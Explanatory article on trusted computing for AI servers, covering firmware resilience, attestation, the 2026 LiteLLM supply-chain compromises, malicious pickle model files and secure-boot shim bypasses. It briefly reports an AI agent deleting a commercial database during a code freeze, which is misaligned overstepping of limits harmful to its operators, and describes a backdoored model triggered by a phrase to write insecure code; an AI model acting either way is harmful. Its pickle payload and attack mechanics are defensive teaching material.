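# Trusted computing for AI systems: protecting, detecting, attesting and recovering from malicious code

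## What the four functions are and where they come from

Trusted computing is a set of techniques for controlling which code a computer runs, detecting changes to that code, and giving others evidence of the machine's state. The techniques rely on cryptographic keys and short fingerprints of code and data, both anchored in hardware that ordinary software cannot rewrite. Many of the standards come from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), a not-for-profit industry body. TCG's *Safeguarding the Future of AI* recommends these techniques to companies that build AI systems and summarizes them as four functions: protect, detect, attest and recover.

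Consider a data-centre server with several graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most large AI models run. Its operator has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose publisher puts the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) online for anyone to copy. When the server starts, its firmware, the low-level software stored in the hardware's own memory, prepares the processor, GPUs and network card, then loads an operating system. The operating system starts a Python program, which loads many library packages and copies the weights into GPU memory. The program then answers requests that customers send over the network. An attacker who can change any of these layers may be able to alter the answers or copy the requests.

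Protecting the server means stopping unauthorised changes before they take effect. For example, when someone tries to install new firmware on the network card, code already on the card checks that the manufacturer signed it and discards it if the check fails. The operator can similarly restrict the model weights by loading only files on an approved list.

Some changes will get past protection, and detection is meant to find them. Each time the server starts, a program can compute the fingerprint of the weights file and compare it with the one the operator recorded when approving the model. A mismatch means the file has changed, but the cause could be a failing disk rather than an intruder.

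A customer at another company cannot run either check because they have no access to the machine, so they rely on attestation. The server sends a signed statement of its measured state. Before the customer sends anything sensitive, their own software, called the verifier, compares that statement with the values that approved code should produce. Recovery means returning the machine to an approved state after tampering by rewriting the firmware from a clean copy, reinstalling the operating system and Python packages, and fetching the model weights again.

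### Hashes, signatures and roots of trust

The fingerprint in these examples is a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, so a 100-gigabyte weights file has a 32-byte hash. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 output, so if a file's hash matches the recorded value, it is for practical purposes the same file. In trusted computing, a hash of code, configuration or data taken before use is called a measurement.

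The comparison shows only whether the file has changed at all, which is a bigger limitation for models than for most software. Changing one weight among seventy billion produces a completely different hash, but so does harmlessly converting the model to a lower numerical precision, and the hash can't be used to tell the two changes apart.

A digital signature links a file's hash to the signer who vouches for it. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. This check is reliable only if the public key really belongs to the signer and the private key stays secret. Anyone who steals the private key can sign malware that passes the check.

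An attacker who controls the component that performs a check also controls the result, so that component needs checking too. This chain of checks has to end at what Regenscheid (2017), in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls a root of trust, a component that everyone must rely on to behave as expected because nothing could detect its misbehaviour. The usual reason for building roots in hardware, given in NIST's *Roots of Trust* (2016), is that malware cannot then tamper with what they do. According to Regenscheid, the vendor is responsible for a root, and the buyer of a GPU server has few ways to check the vendor's work. The server also involves more than one vendor. Regenscheid gives the example of a hard disk controller, which has its own microcontroller and firmware and may need its own root, and a GPU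 is in much the same position.

A chain of trust extends trust from the root to the software that loads later. The first code to run checks or measures the boot firmware before handing over control, the boot firmware does the same for the program that loads the operating system, and so on. A failed check can halt the boot, whereas a measurement only leaves a record for someone to examine. On an ordinary server, the chain ends somewhere around the operating system's kernel, so it doesn't cover the Python packages or the model weights unless the operator sets up further measurement.

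A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor specified by TCG, usually keeps the record. According to *Protecting IoT Ecosystems and AI Leveraging TCG Standards* (Stremlau, 2023), a TPM costs about a dollar, and more than a billion devices have been built to the specification. A TPM stores measurements in registers that software can add to but cannot set to a chosen value. It also holds private keys and signs statements about the registers' contents. Some TPMs are separate chips and others are firmware running on a larger processor.

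A TPM relies on other code to measure the machine and pass it the measurements, so ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module*, the international standard, makes attestation depend on a "Trusted Building Block" outside the TPM. If the code that takes the first measurement falsifies it, the TPM will sign a false record.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates so that the host's operating system should be unable to read or change the code and data inside. A whole virtual machine running in such an area is called a confidential virtual machine. On the example server, a TEE could prevent the operator's own administrators from reading customers' requests. But a customer cannot see from outside whether the program answering is really in a TEE. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI,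 argues that attestation is needed because somebody could otherwise pretend that the hardware was protecting the application.

### From firmware guidelines to a fourth function

Three of the four functions come from work on firmware. Two earlier NIST guidelines had partly covered the subject. According to the UEFI Forum (2019), the industry group behind the standard PC boot firmware, SP 800-147 described a secure way to update firmware, and SP 800-155 described a "measured boot" for detecting and reporting unauthorised modifications. Both dealt with the code that starts the main processor. But a server contains many other devices with their own firmware, and an attacker who destroys that firmware can leave the machine unusable until the manufacturer reprograms it.

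NIST released Special Publication 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), in May 2018. The guidelines cover protection, detection and recovery. Protection means keeping firmware code and critical data (the settings and policies that a device needs to stay secure) free from corruption, for instance by accepting only authentic updates. Recovery means restoring the code and data to a state of integrity when corruption is detected or when an authorised person forces a restoration.

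The definition of detection changed between the 2017 draft and the final text. The draft covered only corrupted firmware and data. The final wording, which the firmware maker AMI reproduces in *Platform Security Starts at the Root of Trust*, adds "or otherwise changed from an authorized state". The addition seems well judged, because an attacker might install an old firmware version that the manufacturer signed but that has a known vulnerability. The file isn't corrupt, but the owner never authorised its return. Model weights raise the same problem, since an intruder can replace one well-formed model with another.

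The guidelines also distinguish three grades of platform, which AMI's *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience* (2023) summarises for buyers:

| Grade | Must block unauthorised changes | Must detect corruption | Must be able to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Yes | No | No |
| Recoverable | No | Yes | Yes |
| Resilient | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three grades require sound roots and chains of trust, but neither Protected nor Recoverable builds on the other. A Recoverable platform may allow a bad write and repair it afterwards, while a Protected one may have no remedy once its defences fail. If a device on a Protected platform can detect damage but not repair it, Regenscheid suggests in the draft that the device at least alert an administrator or stop the machine from booting.

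A grade applies to a whole platform only if every critical device meets it. Critical devices are those the machine needs to get running again and regain full function, which on the example server surely include the GPUs. Suppose every device on the board can block bad updates, detect damage and repair itself, except that the GPUs have no means of recovering their firmware. The server then qualifies only as Protected. A stronger device can help a weaker one fill such a gap. Regenscheid calls the weaker device a symbiont and the stronger one its host, and requires the host itself to meet the guidelines for whatever help it gives.

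NIST defines the platform as the hardware and firmware needed to boot and operate the machine, so SP 800-193 covers only the lower layers of an AI system. It excludes even the program that loads the operating system, because an owner can replace that program without touching the hardware, and it explicitly limits recovery to firmware code and critical data. The Python packages and the weights therefore fall outside its scope. GPUs are covered, but Regenscheid's draft describes them in dated terms, mainly as the part that drives a personal computer's display, and adds that attackers could use them to attack the rest of the system. On the example server, the GPU holds the model and the customers' data.

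The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) took up the three principles in June 2018, a month after NIST published its guidelines, by forming the Cyber Resilient Technologies (CyRes) work group. Rob Spiger of Microsoft, one of the work group's chairs, is among the experts Regenscheid thanks for help with the guidelines. According to TCG's *Cyber Resilient Technologies*, NIST states requirements without prescribing a technology, and CyRes develops technologies that can meet them. The first specification of CyRes building blocks appeared in August 2022. CyRes also extends detection slightly to include noticing that a device still lacks a patch for a known vulnerability.

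Attestation has no heading of its own among these principles. TCG's description of CyRes treats it as one way for a networked device to detect trouble, while a device without a network connection has to rely on standalone checks such as secure boot. The emphasis had shifted somewhat by January 2019, when *TCG Announces New Work Group to Develop Cyber Resilient Technologies* (Security Boulevard, 2019) listed the ability to attest alongside protection, detection and recovery. The article on AI makes it the third of four verbs, with the same standing as the others.

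Treating attestation as a separate function makes sense for rented AI servers because it lets customers judge the state of a machine they don't control. Detection leaves that judgment to the operator who controls the machine, whom the customer may not trust.

Official definitions of attestation differ in how much they say it establishes. NIST's definition, as Smith (2024) quoted it in a Trusted Computing Group (TCG) presentation, describes a procedure in which hardware holds a set of measurements, something signs them, and the party that requested them validates both the signature and the measurements. This procedure can end in a refusal. The *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1*, published in November 2025, defines attestation as the process of determining that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and runs known software without unauthorised modifications. Someone must also act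 on the result. TCG's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) says that a verifier that only logs statements where nobody checks them does nothing for security. The verifier must have something to withhold, such as the customer's data or a decryption key.

### Integrity, confidentiality and good behaviour

Software can be known without being safe, but discussions of trusted computing for AI often confuse the two. Integrity, confidentiality and good behavior are separate properties. Code or data has integrity if it matches the version someone approved. It has confidentiality if nobody outside a chosen group can read it. Code behaves well if it does what the people relying on it want.

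On the example server, the weights need integrity but not confidentiality. They are already public, so keeping them secret gains the operator nothing, but an intruder who edits them can change what every customer receives. Customers' requests do need confidentiality. But a TEE that hides requests from the operator also hides what a malicious program inside the TEE does with them, so the customer has to know which program is running there before the secrecy is useful.

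Neither property guarantees that a model behaves well. Suppose an attacker slipped poisoned examples into the publisher's training data, so that a certain phrase in a request makes the model write insecure code. The publisher signs the finished weights without knowing this. The operator downloads them and finds that the hash matches and the signature is valid. The server then correctly attests to exactly the software and weights that the customer expected, but the model still writes insecure code when a request contains the phrase.

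An AI agent can do damage without an attacker. At an event written up by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes TEEs, Hugo Romero of the chip maker AMD described an agent that deleted a commercial database during a code freeze. Attestation of that agent's code would presumably have passed. The consortium concludes that hardware-backed integrity, confidentiality and attestation should be the minimum for agents, which seems reasonable as long as nobody treats them as sufficient.

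TCG has a partial answer for conventional software. In a 2026 article on attestation, it wrote that a hash becomes meaningful only once it is linked to something like an audit, so that customers know whether anyone reviewed the code behind it. Auditors can read source code, but it is much less clear how they would review a model's seventy billion weights.

### What TCG claims for AI

*Safeguarding the Future of AI* is now dated 15 October 2026, but the Trusted Computing Group had the same text online by May 2024. It is a short advocacy piece with no experiments, and its claims are best read as hypotheses.

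The first function concerns data. According to TCG, a TPM can sign data and verify that it came from a trusted source. A signature does establish origin, but a trusted supplier can sign a poisoned dataset as easily as a clean one.

The four verbs come from TCG's claim about code, which is that a TPM can provide mechanisms to protect against, detect, attest to and recover from any attempt to modify it. TCG considers this especially important for the algorithms in an AI system. Taken literally, the claim overstates what a TPM can do. The module stores measurements and keys and produces signatures, but it cannot rewrite damaged firmware or fetch a clean copy of a Python package. The claim is plausible if "TPM" includes the boot firmware, measuring code, verifier and recovery software around the module. Whether it holds then depends on how well the operator has combined these parts and how far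 up the stack they reach.

For sensors TCG points to the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme for devices too small or cheap for a full TPM. Each device starts from a unique secret in its hardware. At every stage of booting, a one-way function F combines the current secret with the measurement of the next layer of code:

secret for the next layer = F(current secret, measurement of the next layer)

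Changed code therefore produces a different secret and different derived keys, so a modified sensor can no longer pass for the original. TCG also says that DICE can help make sure that sensors "continue to provide accurate data", but this does not follow, because a thermometer with flawless firmware still gives wrong readings if somebody puts it next to a heater. The example server has no sensors of its own, but the same problem applies to any documents and measurements it receives from elsewhere.

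The boldest claim from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) is that its principles can easily prevent a model from deviating when it receives bad or inaccurate data. This claim is about behaviour, but TCG's mechanisms deal with integrity and identity. The group's later *Securing Edge AI through trusted computing*, which covers AI on devices close to where data originates, also moves from guarding models against unauthorised modification to ensuring that they "perform as intended".

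That article describes a working demonstration by the company SecEdge. The application is stored encrypted and locked to one device, and trusted code in a secure enclave verifies it, decrypts it and loads it into memory. This is evidence that a TPM-based design can protect the integrity and confidentiality of an AI application as it moves from storage into memory, but not that the model inside performs as intended.

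Stremlau, an NVIDIA engineer who co-chairs TCG's marketing work group, had made the case more carefully in his 2023 keynote. He divided an AI system into data sets, algorithms, models and training, and listed a goal for each under the words "What we would like to do": secure the flow of data and attest its sources, keep untrusted parties from modifying algorithms, establish the integrity of models and attest them, and identify and attest the sources of training. All four goals concern origin and integrity, and hashes, signatures and hardware keys are at least the right kind of tool for them.

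## How malicious code reaches an AI system

The operator of the example server can approve, check or restore only the code they know about, so the first step is to inventory it. Malicious code can enter through five layers, from lowest to highest: firmware, the operating system and its drivers, Python packages, model files, and anything the system fetches while running, such as tools for an AI agent. Code in a lower layer can usually interfere with everything above it. For instance, a malicious operating system kernel can give the original weights file to the program that computes its hash and an altered copy to the program that loads the model.

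### Firmware, operating system and drivers

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is probably the most useful to an attacker of the server's devices that have their own firmware. It is a separate chip with its own memory and network connection, and it works even when the server is off. Administrators use it to manage the server remotely. They can restart the server, boot it from a disk image elsewhere on the network and, on many models, install new boot firmware. Anyone who takes over the BMC can do the same, and reinstalling the operating system won't remove them.

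GPUs and network cards can read and write the server's main memory directly unless the operator has configured the hardware to restrict their access. Some of their firmware is stored in memory chips on the card. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the driver loads another part of the firmware each time it starts, so an inventory of what the card stores would miss that part.

To change firmware, an attacker generally needs an administrator's credentials, a flaw in the update process, or access to the hardware before delivery. A rented physical machine may also contain altered firmware left by a previous customer who had full control of it.

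The operating system's kernel has access to nearly everything in memory, and part of the GPU driver runs inside the kernel. A malicious driver could therefore copy customers' requests on their way to the GPU or change the weights after the server has checked them. Many operators package their application as a container, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. The container still shares the host's kernel, so a clean container on a compromised host gives little protection. Attackers reach this layer through a tampered driver or system update, a stolen administrator password, or a malicious program in a higher layer that has enough privileges to install code in this one.

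### Python packages and the two LiteLLM compromises

Most Python software comes from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository from which the installer, pip, downloads packages. Each package can require others, which can require others in turn, so an operator who chooses ten packages may run code from hundreds of maintainers. Any of these maintainers can publish a new version that changes what the server runs once the operator installs it, even without administrator rights on the server.

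Attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM onto PyPI twice in 2026. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that passes requests to many different language models through one interface. An operator might well put it in front of the model on the example server. It also stores the access keys for every model provider an organisation uses, which makes it attractive to thieves.

The first attack was on 24 March. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes malicious code in LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 that ran when a program imported the proxy module. Version 1.82.8 also added a .pth file. Python reads .pth files at startup to find packages, but it also executes any line in them that begins with "import". The malware therefore ran whenever anyone started Python on the machine, even if they didn't use LiteLLM. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM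 Supply Chain Attack* (2026) notes that another package might have installed LiteLLM, so people could have the malware without ever choosing LiteLLM.

According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's source on GitHub, so reading the source would not have revealed it. The malware could also install a background service in the operating system, and on clusters it tried to start privileged containers on every node. Deleting the package would not have removed the service or the containers.

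The attackers seem to have entered through Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran in the automated system that tests and builds its releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* traces the compromise to Trivy, and Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP had released a malicious version of the scanner on 19 March. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* describes the underlying fault as a compromised package having access to secrets it should never have had, which the attackers used to publish.

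LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade-press account. LiteLLM routed releases through a private repository, signed its container images, and allowed only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, to publish. It also adopted Trusted Publishers, which lets PyPI accept uploads from a named automated workflow instead of relying on a stored password.

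In October, an attacker used a leaked key to get past all of this without breaking any cryptography. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM had committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of the company's experimental platform for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company noticed the mistake and removed the file but never revoked the key.

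The agent platform could propose code changes on GitHub using an access token that belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full rights. The attacker entered the platform with the leaked master key, copied the token and gained control of every repository. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), which quotes the company's root-cause analysis, dates the theft to 10 October. The attacker then pushed changes that made LiteLLM's automated build jobs send out their secrets, and so obtained tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights.

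The rule about the office laptop might still have stopped the release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week so that engineers could ship daily bug fixes. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had three people's tokens.

On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off branch protection, which prevents people from overwriting protected code, and installed an altered release workflow. This workflow took its source code from Berri-AI/litellm, a repository whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* adds that the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow's records, which left investigators with fewer logs. As in March, the official source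 for the release on GitHub was clean.

LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had entered an internal deployment through a recently patched vulnerability and found the tokens in its logs, where the coding agent Claude Code had sometimes left them in its responses. The root-cause analysis of 23 October instead attributed the theft to the unrevoked key. LiteLLM (2026) has left the earlier posts online but warns that parts of them are wrong and treats the later analysis as authoritative.

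PyPI offered the malicious version, 1.107.0, from 11:39 UTC until about 13:20. The container images stayed available until 14:20, and the attacker had also replaced the images tagged "latest", which many users fetch automatically. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. This figure may overstate the number of victims, since automated build systems may download the same package many times a day, but it also leaves out everyone who fetched a container image.

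LiteLLM normally has about 23 million downloads a week, according to the security firm Socket. At that rate, it would have had roughly 230,000 while the malicious version was on PyPI. Most downloads during that time were therefore probably of older versions, presumably by people who had pinned their software to a release they already knew.

Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that the October malware, like its March predecessor, used Python's startup process. It placed code in a .pth file and in sitecustomize.py, a file that Python imports automatically at startup if it exists. Pip, the obvious tool for checking which version of a package is installed, is itself a Python program, so running it would start the malware again. LiteLLM advised users to delete the files from the command line before running any Python.

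The malware collected credentials for cloud services, code repositories and AI coding tools, along with saved browser logins. It also tried to read the model providers' keys from LiteLLM's database. A second component checked a file on GitHub for the address of further code to run. That file was empty when Socket's researchers looked on 21 October, but the attacker could have added an address at any time.

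About four and a half hours later, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Martin counts that interval from the upload to PyPI, while Help Net Security counts it from the theft of the data. Wiz connected the tests with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models on a victim's cloud account and leave the victim with the bill. In a few environments the attacker also listed the account's users, roles and access keys. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October. The full extent of the October theft may take months to emerge. The March theft became clearer only in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock linked a stolen archive of 153 gigabytes to 2,488 corporate domains.

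According to LiteLLM's own summary, its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release, so a user who checked the signature on the container image would presumably have seen it pass. It is less clear whether the PyPI files also carried provenance attestations, which are signed statements of the repository and workflow that produced a file.

The container image still contained a warning, because its build records gave the wrong name for the source repository, Berri-AI/litellm. Checking only for a valid signature could not have caught this, but someone who compared the name with the correct one character by character could have rejected the image.

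LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing in November. The pipeline now obtains a short-lived certificate that names the workflow, so there is no long-lived key to steal. This is an improvement, but the October attacker did not need to steal a key because they controlled the genuine workflow, which could presumably have obtained a certificate too.

An operator who took reference values from the version LiteLLM published that morning would have approved the malware. It would have been safer to pin LiteLLM, which means installing only a version the operator has already examined, identified by its hash. Pinning seems to have worked in March, when LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its dependencies were pinned. In October the attacker replaced the image itself, so pinning protected only users who had pinned LiteLLM themselves.

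### Model files

A file of weights ought to contain only numbers, but a common way of storing them can also run code. Pickle is Python's format for saving objects to disk. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one of those instructions tells Python to call a function. Python's developers included it for good reason, since some objects can only be rebuilt by calling the function that created them. A programmer chooses that function by giving the object a method named `__reduce__`:

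```python
import os

class Example:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (os.system, ("echo hello",))
```

When someone saves an `Example` object, Python writes the name `os.system` and the text `echo hello` into the file. When the file is opened, Python looks up `os.system`, which runs operating system commands, and calls it with that text. The command runs even if the person opening the file doesn't have the `Example` class and never uses the resulting object. An attacker can replace the greeting with a harmful command and hide the object among genuine weights, and the model may still load and answer normally. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found pickle-based models stealing credentials and opening reverse shells, which are connections that let an attacker type commands on the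 victim's machine. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem, and scanners catch some malicious pickles.

A safe weights format does not protect against malicious code that comes with the model. A model needs a program that specifies how to combine its weights. For established designs, that program is already in a library such as Hugging Face's transformers. A new design needs new code, which the model's author usually puts in Python files in the same online repository as the weights. If the operator loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, transformers downloads and runs those files. The code then has all the privileges of the program that loaded it, which on the example server include access to customers' requests. PyTorch Hub, another source of models, has a similar option, `trust_repo`.

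Siddiq and colleagues found that many developers misunderstand the option, even though its name should be a sufficient warning. In about 600 developer discussions, they found some people who thought the option only allowed the library to load metadata and others who confused it with choosing a fixed revision of the repository. The second confusion is dangerous because, without a fixed revision, the model's author or anyone who takes over the author's account can change the code after the operator has reviewed it.

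To count the models that come with their own code, Siddiq and colleagues collected the file lists of every model repository on five sharing platforms. They included a repository if it had a "custom code" tag or contained Python files with names that the loading libraries look for. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they included every repository.

| Platform | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
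|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |

The total is 46,097 repositories, or just under 2% of those on the five platforms. It may count some models twice, because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024. The method could also include repositories that merely contain a file with a suggestive name. The percentage doesn't measure use, since one famous model can have more users than thousands of obscure ones. Siddiq and colleagues' example of loading a model with `trust_remote_code=True` is DeepSeek-R1, among the best-known open-weight models of 2025.

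To find out what the code does, Siddiq and colleagues ran four automated tools on the 67,009 Python files, out of 128,487, that they judged could run while a model loads. The results show risky programming more than actual attacks. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings there concerned `assert` statements, a minor matter. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe loading of saved objects, which is more serious because code accompanying a model may open pickle files of its own. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, found matches in 7% of the Hugging Face repositories. More than four-fifths of those matches were for a file format used in 3D design, and they do not treat the results as clear evidence of malware.

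The study therefore measures how many models require permission to run code, but not how many of them are malicious. It does show that the platforms do little to contain such code. As of October 2025, only Hugging Face documented automatic scanning of uploads, and none of the five platforms fully isolated custom code while a model loaded. OpenMMLab relied on its maintainers to review each contribution, which is feasible for 16 repositories but not for two million.

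Many operators tailor a general model to a task with an adapter, a small file that adjusts the effect of the model's weights. Adapters deserve the same scrutiny as models because an adapter in pickle format can run code, just as a model in that format can. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* quotes a warning from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, that most models come without cryptographic signatures.

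### Material fetched at run time

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching files or running commands. Agents often use skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts, and tools, which are separate programs the model can call. Users can add both while the system is running. The notes for *v1.83.3-stable*, a 2026 release of the LiteLLM gateway, announced a marketplace where users browse, install and publish skills. A skill can enter the server this way without anyone updating a package or restarting the machine.

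Tools give malicious code a more direct route into an AI system. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between models and other software. When a tool runs on the same machine, the MCP software starts it by running a command from the tool's configuration. In April 2026 the security company OX Security pointed out that Anthropic's MCP development kit would run any command it received. LiteLLM used that kit and let users register new tools, so anyone with an ordinary LiteLLM access key could make it run a command of their choice. LiteLLM fixed the problem, in part by restricting the feature to administrators.

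Other weaknesses have allowed similar attacks. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes how a LiteLLM user with read-only access could reach administrators' functions and make the gateway download and run outside code. SC Media reports that in early 2024 the ShadowRay attacks targeted Ray, a framework for spreading AI work over many machines. Ray did not require a login by default, and many organisations had connected it directly to the internet, so attackers were able to send their own commands to thousands of servers.

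The attacker did not have to alter an approved package in any of these cases. The gateway or framework on disk could match its reference value exactly while running unapproved code. Skills make the boundary between approved and unapproved code even harder to draw, because a skill may contain only English instructions to download a script. A list of permitted programs would not include those instructions, and the agent might carry them out using programs on the list.

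The layers also change at very different speeds, which affects how much work it takes to keep an approved list current. A server's firmware may stay the same for months, whereas LiteLLM, one package among many, moved to weekly minor releases in April 2026. The intervals below are typical.

| Layer | What an attacker changes | Who can legitimately change it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
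| Firmware | Boot code, or the code on the BMC, GPU or network card | The hardware maker, who issues updates, and the administrators who install them | A few times a year |
| Operating system and drivers | The kernel, GPU driver, background services or container host | The system's publisher, the GPU maker and the operator's administrators | Roughly monthly, sooner for urgent fixes |
| Python packages | Package code, startup files or the release pipeline that produces them | The maintainers of each package and its dependencies, and the operator's engineers | Weekly or even daily across the whole set |
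| Model files | Pickle contents, the author's Python code, adapters or the weights | The model's publisher, and anyone who adapts or converts the model for the operator | With each new model or adapter, often every few weeks or months |
| Material fetched at run time | Skills, tool commands or downloaded scripts | Tool and skill authors, administrators, and sometimes ordinary users or the agent itself | At any moment, even during a single request |

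## How to let only authorised firmware, software and models run

Protection means checking new code or data before it takes effect, and each layer of the example server needs its own check. Most of these checks establish where the code or data came from. Regenscheid distinguishes between authentic updates, which come unaltered from the manufacturer, and authorised updates, which the machine's owner has given permission to install. October's malicious LiteLLM release would probably have passed a check on origin alone.

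### A firmware update, step by step

Suppose the maker of the server's network card signs and publishes new firmware, and the operator's update tool sends it to the card. The card then relies on its root of trust for update, which in Regenscheid's draft consists of a key store and code that verifies signatures, both in protected storage.

The key store contains either the maker's public key or a hash of it. If it contains a hash, the update file has to include the public key. The card hashes that key and uses it to check the signature only if the result matches the stored hash. Without the comparison, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with their own key and include the matching public key in the update file.

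The card must finish checking the signature before the new firmware becomes permanent. It can hold the file in working memory until the signature passes and then overwrite the old firmware. Alternatively, it can write the file to a spare region of flash memory and switch to that region after the check, which takes more storage but leaves the old firmware intact if the power fails halfway.

Software can bypass the signature check if it can write to the flash memory another way, so the card has to block all other writes. Regenscheid allows an exception for someone physically at the machine, who may need to repair a card that no longer accepts updates. Using a remote console doesn't count as physical presence. On a rented server, the exception may let the data centre's technicians install firmware that the maker never signed.

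Regenscheid requires devices to be able to refuse genuine but vulnerable old versions. Usually the card stores a minimum version number and refuses anything lower. The signature has to cover the version number, or an attacker could edit it. Owners sometimes have good reason to go back to an older version, for instance when an update makes the card unreliable, so the maker should raise the minimum only when a release fixes a security flaw. Regenscheid also suggests a rollback procedure that requires somebody to be at the machine.

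If someone steals the maker's private key, the card has to stop accepting the matching public key. To allow for this, the maker can keep a master key offline and use it only to approve or replace the everyday signing key. Another option is to replace the key store as part of a firmware update. Rollback protection then matters even more, because reinstalling the old firmware could make the card accept the stolen key again. A replaceable key store also gives attackers one more thing to tamper with, and the new key only helps cards that receive it before they receive the attacker's firmware.

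A valid signature doesn't mean the owner has approved an update. That approval comes from the administrators who can start the update, which on many servers they do through the baseboard management controller. The operator therefore has to limit who holds those administrator accounts and keep a list of approved versions.

### Secure boot and the forgotten shims

Secure boot controls which program the firmware starts next. On most servers, the firmware follows the UEFI standard and checks the program against two lists. The allowed list, db, holds certificates and hashes of acceptable programs, and the forbidden list, dbx, holds revoked certificates and hashes. A program runs only if it matches an entry in db and none in dbx.

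Most manufacturers put Microsoft's certificates in db, including one for other companies' software. Linux distributions release new boot loaders too often to have Microsoft sign each one, so Microsoft signs a small program called a shim. The shim contains the distribution's own certificate and uses it to check the main boot loader, usually GRUB 2, which then checks the kernel.

In July 2026 the security company ESET described 11 old shims that still carried valid Microsoft signatures and could defeat this arrangement. One, from Oracle Linux, accepted a 2015-era copy of GRUB 2 whose `multiboot2` command loads unsigned code. An attacker could copy both files to a server's boot partition and use the command to start any program, even if the server had never run Oracle Linux. The attacker would need administrator rights or some other way to change the boot process, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8863*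 (2026), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database. An intruder with those rights still gains a lot from the attack, because code that runs before the kernel can switch off the kernel's defences.

Secure boot worked as designed here, but it depends on somebody revoking every signed program that becomes unsafe, and that didn't happen. Nobody could do it without a full list of what Microsoft had signed, and public review of shims began only in 2017. ESET thinks nobody can reliably say how many older shims remain.

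Microsoft fixed the problem on 9 June 2026, nearly four months after ESET's report, by adding the 11 hashes to dbx. The fix protects a server only once its copy of dbx is updated, which on Linux usually happens through the Linux Vendor Firmware Service. Microsoft's signing certificate expired later that month, but this made no difference because the firmware ignores the expiry date.

Revoking programs one at a time uses up the limited space in dbx. Firmware typically has 32 kilobytes for it, and the response to a single GRUB 2 flaw in 2020 used about 10 kilobytes. Shim 15.3 and later therefore also check a boot loader's generation number and refuse any below a set minimum. An attacker can avoid this check by using an older shim.

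The problem extends beyond shims. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) lists diagnostic shells and a boot loader that hardware makers had signed with their own keys. Some of the shells' commands can rewrite memory or firmware settings. Gigabyte promised to remove its tool from its update packages, but AMD declined to issue a vulnerability number because the affected products were out of support.

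A server won't start if a dbx update lists its own boot loader. Sarvepalli, writing for CERT/CC about a similar bypass, advises vendors to test updates first and notes that db sometimes has to be updated before dbx. For stricter control, an operator can remove Microsoft's certificate for third-party software and enrol their own. Secure boot then checks for the owner's authorisation, because the server starts only what its owner has signed. But some GPUs and network cards supply start-up code signed under the Microsoft certificate, so removing the certificate can stop them from working during boot.

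### Drivers, the system image and packages

An administrator can configure the Linux kernel to refuse drivers without a valid signature. On an AI server, this can block the GPU driver, because operators often compile part of it to match their kernel, which leaves that part unsigned. They can sign it with a Machine Owner Key, which the shim bootloader accepts once someone has enrolled it during boot. The private key should stay on another machine, so that an intruder with administrator rights on the server can't use it to sign a malicious driver.

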